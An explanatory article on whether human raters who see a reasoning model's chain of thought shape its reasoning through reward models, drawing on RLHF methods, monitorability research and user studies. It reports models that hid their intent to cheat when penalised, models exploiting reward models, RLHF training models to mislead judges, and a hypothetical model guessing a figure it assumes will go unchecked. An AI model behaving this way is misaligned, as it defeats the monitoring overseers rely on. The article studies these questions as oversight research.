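# Human Raters Who See Chains of Thought: How Their Preferences Reach Reward Models and Shape Reasoning

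## How reasoning models are trained and where human judgement enters

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working is called the chain of thought (CoT), and the answer or action that follows, which is meant for the user, is the final output. Some developers, including OpenAI, try not to reward or punish the chain of thought during training, because they want to read it for signs that the model is cheating or deceiving someone. Human judgement may still affect it indirectly. Paid annotators and ordinary users compare model responses, developers train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and the second model's score becomes the reward for the first. If the people comparing responses can also read the reasoning, it may sway their judgements, which may then shape reasoning that no grader has read.

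*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes an example from an intermediate stage of training. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. Between two tags that mark off its reasoning, the model squares both sides, isolates the inner root, squares again and reaches a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes "Wait, wait" and goes back to the first line to check the derivation. All of this is chain of thought. The final output, the expression for the sum, belongs between a second pair of tags, and a user who saw only that expression would not know the model had rechecked its steps.

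### From comparisons to a reward model

A program can check the answer to that question, but not whether an explanation is clear or a letter tactful. For such tasks, developers rely on comparisons between responses instead. *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gives two responses to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter the shorter blue wavelengths more. The other attributes the colour to light and "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater picks the first, and the record of that choice is a preference label.

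Raters express their preferences in different ways. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes Anthropic's early work, in which a paid labeller talked with the model and marked a preference between two answers on an eight-point scale. The developers then reduced this rating to a record of which answer was preferred. Chat applications sometimes show users two responses side by side or ask for a thumbs up or down, though some companies use these clicks to evaluate their models but not to train them. A choice between two responses is relative, so when both are wrong, the rater still picks the less bad one. Lambert adds that there has been little research on how small changes in the interface affect users. Whether the screen displays the model's reasoning is one such difference.

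Some raters are AI models. For the helpfulness part of its training, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses and had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair four times. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. Reasoning can't sway a human rater when a model judges the pair, so how much the rater effect could matter in practice depends partly on that balance.

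To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. The chance that a rater prefers A depends only on how far A's score is above B's, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%.

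A reward model is usually a language model with one extra layer, added so that it outputs a single number r for a prompt and response. Developers train it by minimising the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all labelled pairs. The loss is about 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, so there is little to correct. When the chosen response is two points behind, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores towards reversing their order.

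Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation. It has no term for the circumstances in which the rater judged. Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that the single score reflects the annotators' psychology and culture, the interface they used and the framing of the comparison, along with helpfulness and honesty. A label records only which response the rater chose, so choosing response A because its reasoning looked careful produces the same label as choosing it because its answer was better.

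### What reinforcement learning does with the score

The model in training is known as the policy, because one can treat it as a probability distribution over everything it might write. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the quantity

J = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

where x is a prompt, y is the response, and the KL term measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the one it started from. The constant β sets the price of moving. In a reasoning model the response has two parts, and developers must decide which of them the reward model reads. A reward model is CoT-blind if it receives the prompt and the final output but not the chain of thought. Outcome-only training goes further and computes the entire reward from the final output.

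Such training still changes the reasoning, as the procedure behind DeepSeek-R1 shows. For each question, the policy generates 16 complete responses, including the reasoning. Each response receives a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones end up at about +1.7 and the wrong ones at about −0.6. The update then makes responses with positive values more probable and the others less probable. Because it applies to the chain of thought as well as the answer, a habit that often precedes right answers, such as double-checking, becomes more common even though it isn't rewarded directly. The same happens to habits that appear alongside right answers but don't help produce them.

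DeepSeek-R1-Zero came close to outcome-only training. It was rewarded equally for correct answers and for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, and during training its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The released model, DeepSeek-R1, was trained with more kinds of reward. Its helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, which DeepSeek said was meant to minimise interference with the reasoning. But its safety reward model also scored the reasoning, and another reward measured the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. One training run can thus include some rewards that depend on the reasoning and others that do not, so a developer's statement that one reward ignores the reasoning does not show whether the others do.

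### Why developers want the reasoning left ungraded

Training on outputs makes a model less likely to show what graders punish, such as a plan to rig a test. If the reward also depended on the chain of thought, the model would become less likely to show such a plan there too, but it could still act on it. This is the argument for leaving the chain of thought ungraded. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, compares ungraded reasoning to a model's internal activations. Training shapes this reasoning only through its contribution to a well-rewarded answer, so it may contain things that would lose reward if the output showed them.

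When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it could not train policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought if it was to monitor it for signs of, say, manipulation. Raters who see the chain of thought would reintroduce user preferences through their ratings. In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI advised developers against strong optimization pressure on the reasoning, after an experiment in which models penalised for "bad thoughts" continued to cheat and hid their intent.

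Leaving the chain of thought ungraded removes one incentive for the model to conceal its reasoning, but does not guarantee candour. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why the written reasoning may be informative at all. The stronger is that some tasks require it. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information cannot flow from later layers back to earlier ones except through the text the model writes, so a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought. The second is that models tend to reason in writing even on easier tasks that do not require it, though training could erode this tendency. Even on hard tasks, the incriminating part of the reasoning may be short enough for the model to leave it unwritten.

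### Monitorability and faithfulness

Developers hope to keep chains of thought monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it deceived a user or relied on a hint. The monitor may be a person or another model, and a better monitor can learn more from the same text, so the monitorability of a chain of thought depends on the reader as well as the text.

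A chain of thought is faithful to the extent that it reflects the computation that produced the output. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses different tests for faithfulness and monitorability. In the faithfulness test, a second model reads the first model's reasoning on one question and tries to predict its answer to an altered version. In the monitorability test, the experimenters change the input and check whether an outside reader can detect the influence of that change in the reasoning.

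Faithfulness and monitorability can diverge. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a model analyse code for security flaws. They found a direction in its internal activations associated with the step of identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is some evidence, at the edge of statistical significance, that the stated step played a part in the answer. Yet a jury of three language models, which saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, matched the human grading of the analyses only 42% of the time, while always giving the most common grade would have matched 53%. In a second case, a monitor correctly identified answers that had changed under a hint from an authority, but seven analyses of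 the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. A rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success is weak evidence about the reasoning. The study makes the distinction credible, but grading a technical analysis is quite different from catching a model misbehaving, and the study does not show how often the two properties diverge in the cases developers worry about.

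Researchers also disagree about whether monitoring needs faithfulness. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, make it one of five conditions that must all hold. The others are that the reasoning exists and is necessary for complex tasks, that people can read it, that the monitor catches harmful behaviour, and that the reasoning gives the monitor more information than the actions alone would. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) argues that a chain of thought can give a monitor useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain the answer. The second view seems right when the monitor is looking for a single warning sign, because a chain of thought that omits half of the computation may still mention a plan to cheat. Korbak and colleagues treat tests of faithfulness as a proxy for monitorability, and their proposal about raters concerns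 monitorability.

Some frontier models' chains of thought are already becoming harder to monitor. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that most frontier reasoning models were fairly monitorable and that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not materially changed this. By September 2026, it had disclosed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, though its safety overview for the model still describes preserving monitorability as a core goal. Davies and Bearman cite this decrease alongside Google DeepMind's remark that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Nothing in these disclosures suggests that raters caused the change. Press reports that Davies and Bearman cite suggest that the cause in Astra is an architecture that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

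### The hypothesis about raters

Korbak and colleagues put the idea forward in July 2025, in a paragraph on indirect optimization pressure. Optimization pressure is the tendency of training to make a property of the text more or less common depending on whether it goes with higher or lower reward. The paper suggests that if people who rate outputs also see the chain of thought, "it might affect human preferences which are then distilled into reward models", which developers then use in CoT-blind training. The paper raises this possibility in a single sentence, without an experiment or an estimate of the effect's size.

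The paper lists other ways that training can put pressure on the reasoning. Developers may grade it directly, for example by rewarding a chain of thought for being short or free of offensive content. A reward on outputs may also affect the reasoning, because at least some of the same weights generate both. And when developers use a monitor to find and patch the loopholes that models exploit in training, they may select, over successive training runs, for reasoning that does not reveal the exploit.

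The raters' route needs spillover for its last step. What it adds is a different origin for the preference, which arises partly from text that the reward model never receives. Followed from beginning to end, it has four links, and a failure at any one of them would stop the effect:

1. Raters see the chain of thought when they judge the final output.
2. What they read there changes which response they prefer.
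3. The CoT-blind reward model picks up the change, through features of the outputs that go with the reasoning raters liked or disliked.
4. Reinforcement learning on the reward model's score alters the chain of thought along with the output.

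## When raters and users can read a model's reasoning

A developer can easily check the first link because it knows what its raters see on their screens, but outsiders have little evidence. Some developers have described annotators who work directly on the reasoning, and several let users read it. But OpenAI did not say, when it announced its first reasoning model, whether people who compare final outputs also see the reasoning, and neither did Anthropic when it described its crowd workers.

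### Annotators who work on the reasoning itself

Raters read the reasoning when their job is to judge it. In process supervision, developers reward a model for the steps it takes, not only for the answer it reaches. The best-known example is PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. Annotators marked each step in model-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions, but not to train the model that wrote them. Korbak and colleagues, who cite this work, note that such supervision could lead models to reason more safely, though it might also make the reasoning less faithful.

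PRM800K shows that a developer has paid people to read reasoning on a large scale. Its annotators explicitly rated the reasoning itself, so it isn't an example of the raters' route.

Before reinforcement learning, DeepSeek wanted a few thousand examples of good reasoning for its model to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how annotators rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote further examples in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek preferred "I", and R1 tends to use it where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided the first person. The reason was mainly commercial, since users find a response more engaging when the reasoning reads like someone's own thoughts. DeepSeek acknowledged that this style might also lead users to trust the model more than they should.

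The company made similar choices later in training. It assembled about 600,000 more examples of reasoning for the model to imitate and threw out chains of thought that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. For tasks such as writing and translation, it asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening in which the model works out what the user needs.

Human taste therefore shaped R1's reasoning before any reward model trained on preferences had scored a response. An agreeable tone in R1's reasoning is not evidence that raters' preferences reached it through a reward model that doesn't see the chain of thought, because imitation would explain the tone equally well. A test of whether preferences reach the reasoning this way would have to rule out imitation, for instance by starting two training runs from the same model and changing only what the raters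 see.

### What raters see when they compare answers

Neither of DeepSeek-R1's two reward models is known to have learned from human raters who saw the chain of thought. The helpfulness model did not receive the reasoning as input, and its labels came from another language model. The safety model did receive the reasoning, and it was trained on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek does not say whether people or models applied those labels.

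Each general prompt received a score from one of these two models. DeepSeek used 66,000 prompts to train for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness, so the helpfulness model, which did not read the reasoning, scored most of them. But DeepSeek also rewarded the model being trained for keeping its reasoning in one language, and it did so on every kind of prompt, including the helpfulness prompts. Under this reward, a chain of 1,000 words with 100 in another language earns 0.9. The reward slightly lowered the model's performance, and DeepSeek justified it by saying that people prefer readable reasoning.

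DeepSeek also used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training against them could teach the policy to exploit the reward model. R1 is therefore poorly suited to studying the raters' effect, though it is one of the few models whose developer has described its rewards in this much detail.

In 2024 OpenAI said that it could not train user preferences onto the chain of thought, but it disclosed little about its procedure. Taken strictly, the statement would rule out showing the reasoning to raters whose labels feed a reward model, though the company did not say so explicitly. It did describe an evaluation in which human trainers compared anonymised responses from o1-preview, its new reasoning model, and the older GPT-4o. The trainers strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding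 and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. They probably saw only the answers, because GPT-4o is not a reasoning model and a visible chain of thought would have identified the o1-preview response. However, OpenAI may have collected its training labels differently.

In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that integrating its behaviour policies into the chain of thought was an effective way to teach the model human values, yet it also says that it cannot train policy compliance onto the chain of thought. These claims are hard to reconcile, though they may be compatible if the model learned to reason about the policies from examples and no reward then graded its reasoning. OpenAI does not explain this in the announcement. If that is what it meant, its principle restricts rewards but leaves the company free to shape the reasoning by other means.

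OpenAI's later assurances also concern direct pressure. In December 2025 OpenAI described the chain of thought as a private space in which training does not punish the model for what it thinks. It had earlier told METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, that GPT-5 had faced no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning. Both statements could be true even if raters read the model's reasoning, because a reward model that cannot see the reasoning would never punish the text itself. OpenAI concedes that indirect pressures could still make reasoning harder to monitor, but its example is of the model avoiding lines of thought that lead to low rewards, and it does not mention raters.

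Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small reasoning model, says that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 repeats the phrase. Preference selection presumably means choosing between responses, but the phrase doesn't indicate whether the workers can read the reasoning.

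The company has been more open about pressure on the reasoning in general. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) wrote that training had put some optimization pressure on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. This probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning, and Anthropic added that training might also have made the reasoning less faithful in other, indirect ways. It gave METR further details. Anthropic had no strict policy against such pressure, but said it had moved away from the practice in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 so that it could rely somewhat more on what those models write.

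The episode shows how uncertain a developer can be about its own training. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* (2025) quotes a passage about "internal miscommunications" on the subject. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the exposure of Opus 4's reasoning to unclear priorities at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026). Technical errors later exposed the reasoning of other Claude models to graders, including in a small fraction of Mythos 5's training episodes. If a developer can lose track of whether its graders read the reasoning, it could also lose track of whether its raters do. Raters often work through outside platforms, and their labels look the same whether or not they read the reasoning.

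As of autumn 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed even less, and neither had said whether it trained on the chain of thought at all. So OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have not disclosed whether the first link holds for paid comparisons of final outputs, and outsiders can't reasonably estimate how common it is.

Automated graders reduce the need for human ones in some of this work. In *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a research method for safety training, a language model reads the reasoning and awards half a point if it identifies every risk in the request and half a point if it contains nothing harmful. Where developers adopt methods like this, training puts direct pressure on the reasoning, whether or not any person sees it.

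### Users who read the reasoning

It is much easier to establish what users can see. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot hide the reasoning. *What Is Reasoning* (2026) notes that companies that keep their models' weights private usually hide it, but also mentions a paper showing how to extract it from such models. Some closed models are exceptions. When OpenAI compared the monitorability of its own models with that of others in December 2025, it included Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic gave access to the full chain of thought.

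The public record on Claude Haiku 4.5 comes close to documenting the first link for users. According to Anthropic, users can read the model's reasoning after it answers, and in the vast majority of cases they see all of it. Anthropic trained the model partly on data from users who had opted in, and its training methods included reinforcement learning from human feedback. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* (2025) lists the company's own products and human annotation among its data sources.

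That still doesn't show that a developer trained a reward model on ratings from people who had read the reasoning. User data may consist only of prompts, like those DeepSeek took from consenting users for its helpfulness data, and a developer may use any ratings only for evaluation. Haiku 4.5 also answers without extended reasoning by default, so users see a chain of thought only if they have turned extended reasoning on. These users probably differ from the rest, perhaps because they bring harder problems or care more about how the model works. Some of them will give feedback without reading the reasoning, so the number of people who can see it is only an upper limit on the number it might influence.

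Public comparison sites, where visitors vote between two unnamed models, would raise the same problem if they displayed reasoning. Voters could also recognize a model with a distinctive style of reasoning, so the votes might no longer be blind.

### When people read a summary

Many users see a summary instead of the raw text. OpenAI and Anthropic use "summary" to mean a shortened account of the reasoning, written by a model, while DeepSeek uses it for the final output. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning and showed users only a summary. When Haiku 4.5's reasoning is very long, users see the raw text up to a certain point, then a summary of the rest written by a second copy of the model. A separate, smaller model wrote the summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

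Raters who see only a summary of a model's reasoning can miss problems in the original. Suppose a model reasons that the user is unlikely to check a figure, so a guess will do, and the summary reads "estimated the missing figure". A rater who would have marked the response down after reading the original may not object to the summary. The rating is then based on the summariser's wording, but training applies the resulting reward to the model that wrote the original.

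How this affects the raters' route depends on the summariser. If it leaves out passages that people dislike, their ratings put no pressure on the policy to stop writing them, which is good for monitoring. If it gives all reasoning much the same tone, raters see fewer differences, and the effect should shrink. A summariser might also make a careless chain of thought look methodical, so that ratings reward the policy for care it did not take. A developer could even change its raters' preferences by switching summarisers, without changing the policy. These are inferences from how the set-up works. Measuring the effect would mean giving comparable raters the same answers with the raw chain of thought, with a summary and with neither.

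To make up for hiding o1's chain of thought, OpenAI also trained the model to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer. Raters can then read those ideas, and a reward model that sees only the answer can score them. Hiding the raw chain of thought therefore removes one influence on raters, but some of the reasoning still reaches them through the answer.

### The dispute over showing reasoning to users

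Hiding the reasoning has drawbacks for users. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), called it frustrating that developers who build on o1 pay for reasoning they never see. The reasoning also often shows where a model has misread an instruction, which can be hard to work out from a wrong answer. OpenAI acknowledged that its decision had disadvantages and gave three reasons for it: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought later. Competitive advantage has nothing to do with safety, so the decision is only partial evidence of how much OpenAI worried about users' preferences.

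Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should make reasoning public and declined to recommend for or against it. Publishing the reasoning could let users notice and report problems in it. But a developer whose users can read the reasoning has legal and reputational reasons to make it look safe, and may start supervising the text directly, which could destroy its value for monitoring. OpenAI, with a related concern, did not want users to see reasoning it had left untrained, because that reasoning might include things the company would not publish under its own name.

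DeepSeek's experience gives this worry some support. R1's reasoning was meant for users to read, and the company rewrote it in the first person and rewarded it for staying in one language, both partly to please them. Korbak and colleagues had feared that legal and reputational pressure would lead to this kind of direct shaping, whereas DeepSeek's motive was to make its product more appealing. Sonnet 3.7 is a weaker example. Users could read its full reasoning and its training put pressure on that reasoning, but Anthropic has not said that the pressure resulted from users being able to read it.

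Both cases involve direct pressure, which a developer can choose whether to apply. Raters' preferences could shape the reasoning without any such choice, if users can click a feedback button beneath a visible chain of thought and a reward model is trained on those clicks. Hiding the reasoning from the public prevents this, but the developer may still show it to paid annotators.

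## How reading the reasoning changes human judgements

Showing raters the chain of thought can affect the reward model only if reading it changes how they judge responses. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on trust in AI, in which people decide whether to accept an answer or follow a recommendation. Seeing the reasoning changes their decisions, though sometimes by only a few percentage points.

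A chain of thought can affect a rater's judgement in four ways. It may contain evidence about whether the answer is correct, such as an arithmetic error. It may make any answer, right or wrong, seem more credible. Raters may like or dislike its style. They may also object to a thought in it, such as a remark that the user will never check a figure, even when the answer is sound.

Raters who use the reasoning to catch mistakes give more accurate training labels, but those who mark a response down for an objectionable thought give labels that penalize the kind of passage a monitor looks for. It is a separate question whether a reward model that never sees the reasoning can learn either preference.

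Research on how people respond to explanations of AI advice is older than reasoning models. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a paper on how users scrutinise chatbots' replies, reviews some of it. Explanations can make people rely on advice more without improving their decisions. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when the sources offer weak support. The review also separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice. A preference label records a choice, so experiments that record people's decisions are better evidence about raters than surveys of their trust in a model.

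### Answers that people could not check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing a chain of thought helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation, but most didn't know enough to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and received $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement, so they had a reason to read carefully.

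There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the question and the answer. The second also saw R1's full chain of thought, and the third saw another model's summary of it. The fourth saw an argument that DeepSeek-V3 wrote afterwards in favour of the answer, and the fifth saw arguments by the same model both for and against the answer.

The paper reports recall (R), the share of correct answers that participants accepted, and precision (P), the share of accepted answers that were correct. Because half of the answers were right, these two numbers also determine the share of wrong answers that participants accepted:

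W = R × (1 − P) / P

For the group that saw only answers, R is 60.9% and P is 53.3%, so W is about 53%. For the group that saw the chain of thought, R is 76.0% and P is 57.9%, so W is about 55%.

| What participants saw with the question | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers (derived) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Answer and chain of thought | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
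| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing the chain of thought raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 percentage points and acceptance of wrong ones by 2. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" and raise acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. If the chain of thought had only persuaded people, both rates should have risen by similar amounts. The paper also reports acceptance of wrong answers directly, as 54.2% without the chain of thought and 54.0% with it. This differs slightly from the derived 2-point rise and supports the conclusion even less.

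The chain of thought probably both persuaded and informed participants. Suppose it made them more willing to accept any answer and also moved them towards the correct verdict. The figures then imply a general push towards acceptance of about 8.5 points and a shift towards the correct verdict of about 6.6 points. These add up to the 15-point rise in acceptance of correct answers and nearly cancel for wrong ones, leaving a rise of 2 points. Participants still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The paper's conclusion that the chain of thought did not help people reject wrong answers therefore holds, although it did help them recognise correct ones.

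By the same measure, the one-sided argument pushed people towards acceptance by nearly 10 points and towards the correct judgement by 4.5. The text that argued for and against the answer improved accuracy as much as the chain of thought did, with almost no general push towards acceptance. Palod and colleagues compare this text to a peer review that lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and leaves the verdict to someone else. They say it was the only text that led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone, but their direct figures show that the summary did too, by small margins. The clearer advantage of the two-sided text is that people who read it accepted the fewest wrong answers.

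All of these differences are uncertain. With 25 people in a group, each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements and has a standard error of about five points. The 15-point rise for correct answers is a little over twice the standard error of the difference, and the gain in accuracy is only about 1.3 times its standard error. Each person made eight judgements, which are unlikely to be independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

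Participants also said how familiar each problem was. When they could not solve it, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the chain of thought. When they already knew the answer, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone and 63.6% with the chain of thought. This might mean that reasoning helps novice raters and distracts expert ones. But few participants knew the answers, and they assessed their own knowledge, so the difference for experts may be due to chance.

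Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful, compared with 35.6% when they did not. They were also less accurate when they found it helpful (55.8% against 66.7%). However, they rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. The lower accuracy is therefore not clear evidence that good-looking reasoning misled them.

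### Advice from a model that lacks a key fact

Another experiment gives stronger evidence of persuasion, because participants knew that the model was missing something important. In the preregistered study *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to play hiring managers. Each participant saw ten past hiring decisions and then judged 40 candidates, who were scored from 1 to 5 on education and experience. A third score, for personality fit, counted most in the formula that determined the right decision.

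For the first 20 candidates, neither the participant nor the AI model saw the personality score. For the last 20, only the participant saw it, and the experimenters told participants so. Participants first decided alone, then saw the model's recommendation and made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents for each correct one. Before the recommendation, some saw only a spinner and the words "AI is thinking". Others saw a brief or an extensive account of the reasoning, adapted from the chain of thought of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

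When people had the additional score, they agreed with the model 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with the brief version and 81.7% with the extensive one. They deferred to the model more after reading its reasoning, even though the reasoning could not contain any information about personality fit. The effect was smaller when people and the model had the same information. Agreement rose from 88.7% to 90.0% with the brief version, an increase that just missed statistical significance, and to 90.7% with the extensive one.

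The personality score improved participants' decisions, but by less when they saw the reasoning. Accuracy rose between the two halves of the experiment by 18.2 points without reasoning, 16.2 with the brief version and 15.0 with the extensive one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning crowded out people's own knowledge. This is plausible, but reasoning had also modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when the model was better placed than the participants, and that left less room for improvement. The smaller gains may therefore partly reflect a better start rather than worse decisions at the end.

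The amount of reasoning made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with the model. The brief version gave one line of reasoning for the recommendation, and the extensive version gave three for the same recommendation. This suggests that part of the effect comes from seeing any reasoning at all, which people may take as a sign that the model has thought about the case. If so, that part of the effect may matter less when raters compare two responses that both include reasoning.

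### Flaws that readers catch and flaws they miss

Raters in practice are likely to see reasoning of varying quality. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this by showing 800 people one case each: an image with a short description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind the verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. The researchers had damaged the rest by removing a necessary step or by adding a contradiction or an invented detail. They also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

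Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported an error in 39.4% of cases with an omission, 69.0% with a contradiction and 66.3% with an invented detail. They also reported an error in 15.5% of cases without one, so the rate for omissions is about 24 points above the false alarm rate.

Participants then rated their agreement with the verdict from 1 to 7. The average was 4.21 when the reasoning was sound, 4.00 when it had an omission, 3.52 when it had a contradiction and 3.38 when it had an invented detail. The researchers had paired each scenario with both a correct and an incorrect verdict, according to a benchmark's labels, so flawed reasoning did not indicate a wrong verdict. People still agreed less with verdicts that followed from visibly bad reasoning. This is close to the effect that the raters' route requires, in which the text people see changes how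 they judge an output. The comparison is imperfect because each scenario came with only one type of reasoning, and some scenarios may have been more contentious than others.

When the reasoning was flawed, participants who noticed the error rated their agreement with the verdict at 3.30 on average. Those who missed it averaged 4.08, close to the score for sound reasoning. Noticing the error may have lowered agreement, or people who already disagreed with the verdict may have read the reasoning more critically. Park and colleagues could not assign people to notice errors, so they do not claim to know which explanation is right. They also asked everyone to look for an error first, and raters without that instruction might notice fewer errors.

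When GPT-5.2 examined the reasoning of six models that work with images and text, it found omissions in about 56% to 68% of cases. Some of these may be harmless, since a step can be too obvious to mention. But raters can't penalize an omission they don't notice, so their preferences probably influence what models write in their reasoning more than what they leave out.

The tone of the reasoning affected scrutiny more than agreement. Participants flagged errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged reasoning, 47.0% with neutral reasoning and 40.5% with confident reasoning. Average agreement was 3.70, 3.85 and 3.78 respectively, and trust barely changed. The authors conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny without changing how much people endorse the output. However, the flagging rates appear to include sound reasoning as well as flawed, because the average for the three kinds of flaw alone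 would be about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore be fewer false alarms.

The lack of an effect on agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Even if noticing an error lowered agreement by 0.78 points, the full difference between 4.08 and 3.30, a 6.5 percentage point drop in detection would raise average agreement by only 0.05 points. An experiment of this size could easily miss such a small change, though it might still add up across hundreds of thousands of preference labels.

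### Models that learn to convince

Before these studies, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards meant to stand in for human approval, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. They found that training made the models better at convincing the judges in a reading test and a programming test, but not better at the tasks themselves.

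In the reading test, the model answered a question about a story and argued for its answer. The reward model received the argument as part of the output, so training rewarded that text directly. When raters see chains of thought, their preferences can instead be affected by reasoning that no reward model receives. The experiment is still relevant because the judges' opinion of an answer depended on the text that came with it.

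In a further experiment, reported in the appendix, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers and for programs that passed all their tests. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading test, the training had not improved the model's explanations, and many judges found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. Raters who read the chain of thought of a model trained only on outcomes might likewise undervalue a correct answer because the reasoning is hard to follow.

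The main result has since drawn serious criticism from Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who examined the code for the reading test in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The code cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model being trained therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't check the answer because it didn't receive the story, so training could reward little except a plausible argument. In the critics' reruns of the original set-up, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

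The critics then repeated one version of the experiment with a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but truncated the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the test with human judges or rerun the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problems were also missing their endings.

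Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique published on the forum LessWrong. They said that cutting off long inputs is common in training software, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics object that the original paper mentioned neither limitation and presented its set-up as standard practice.

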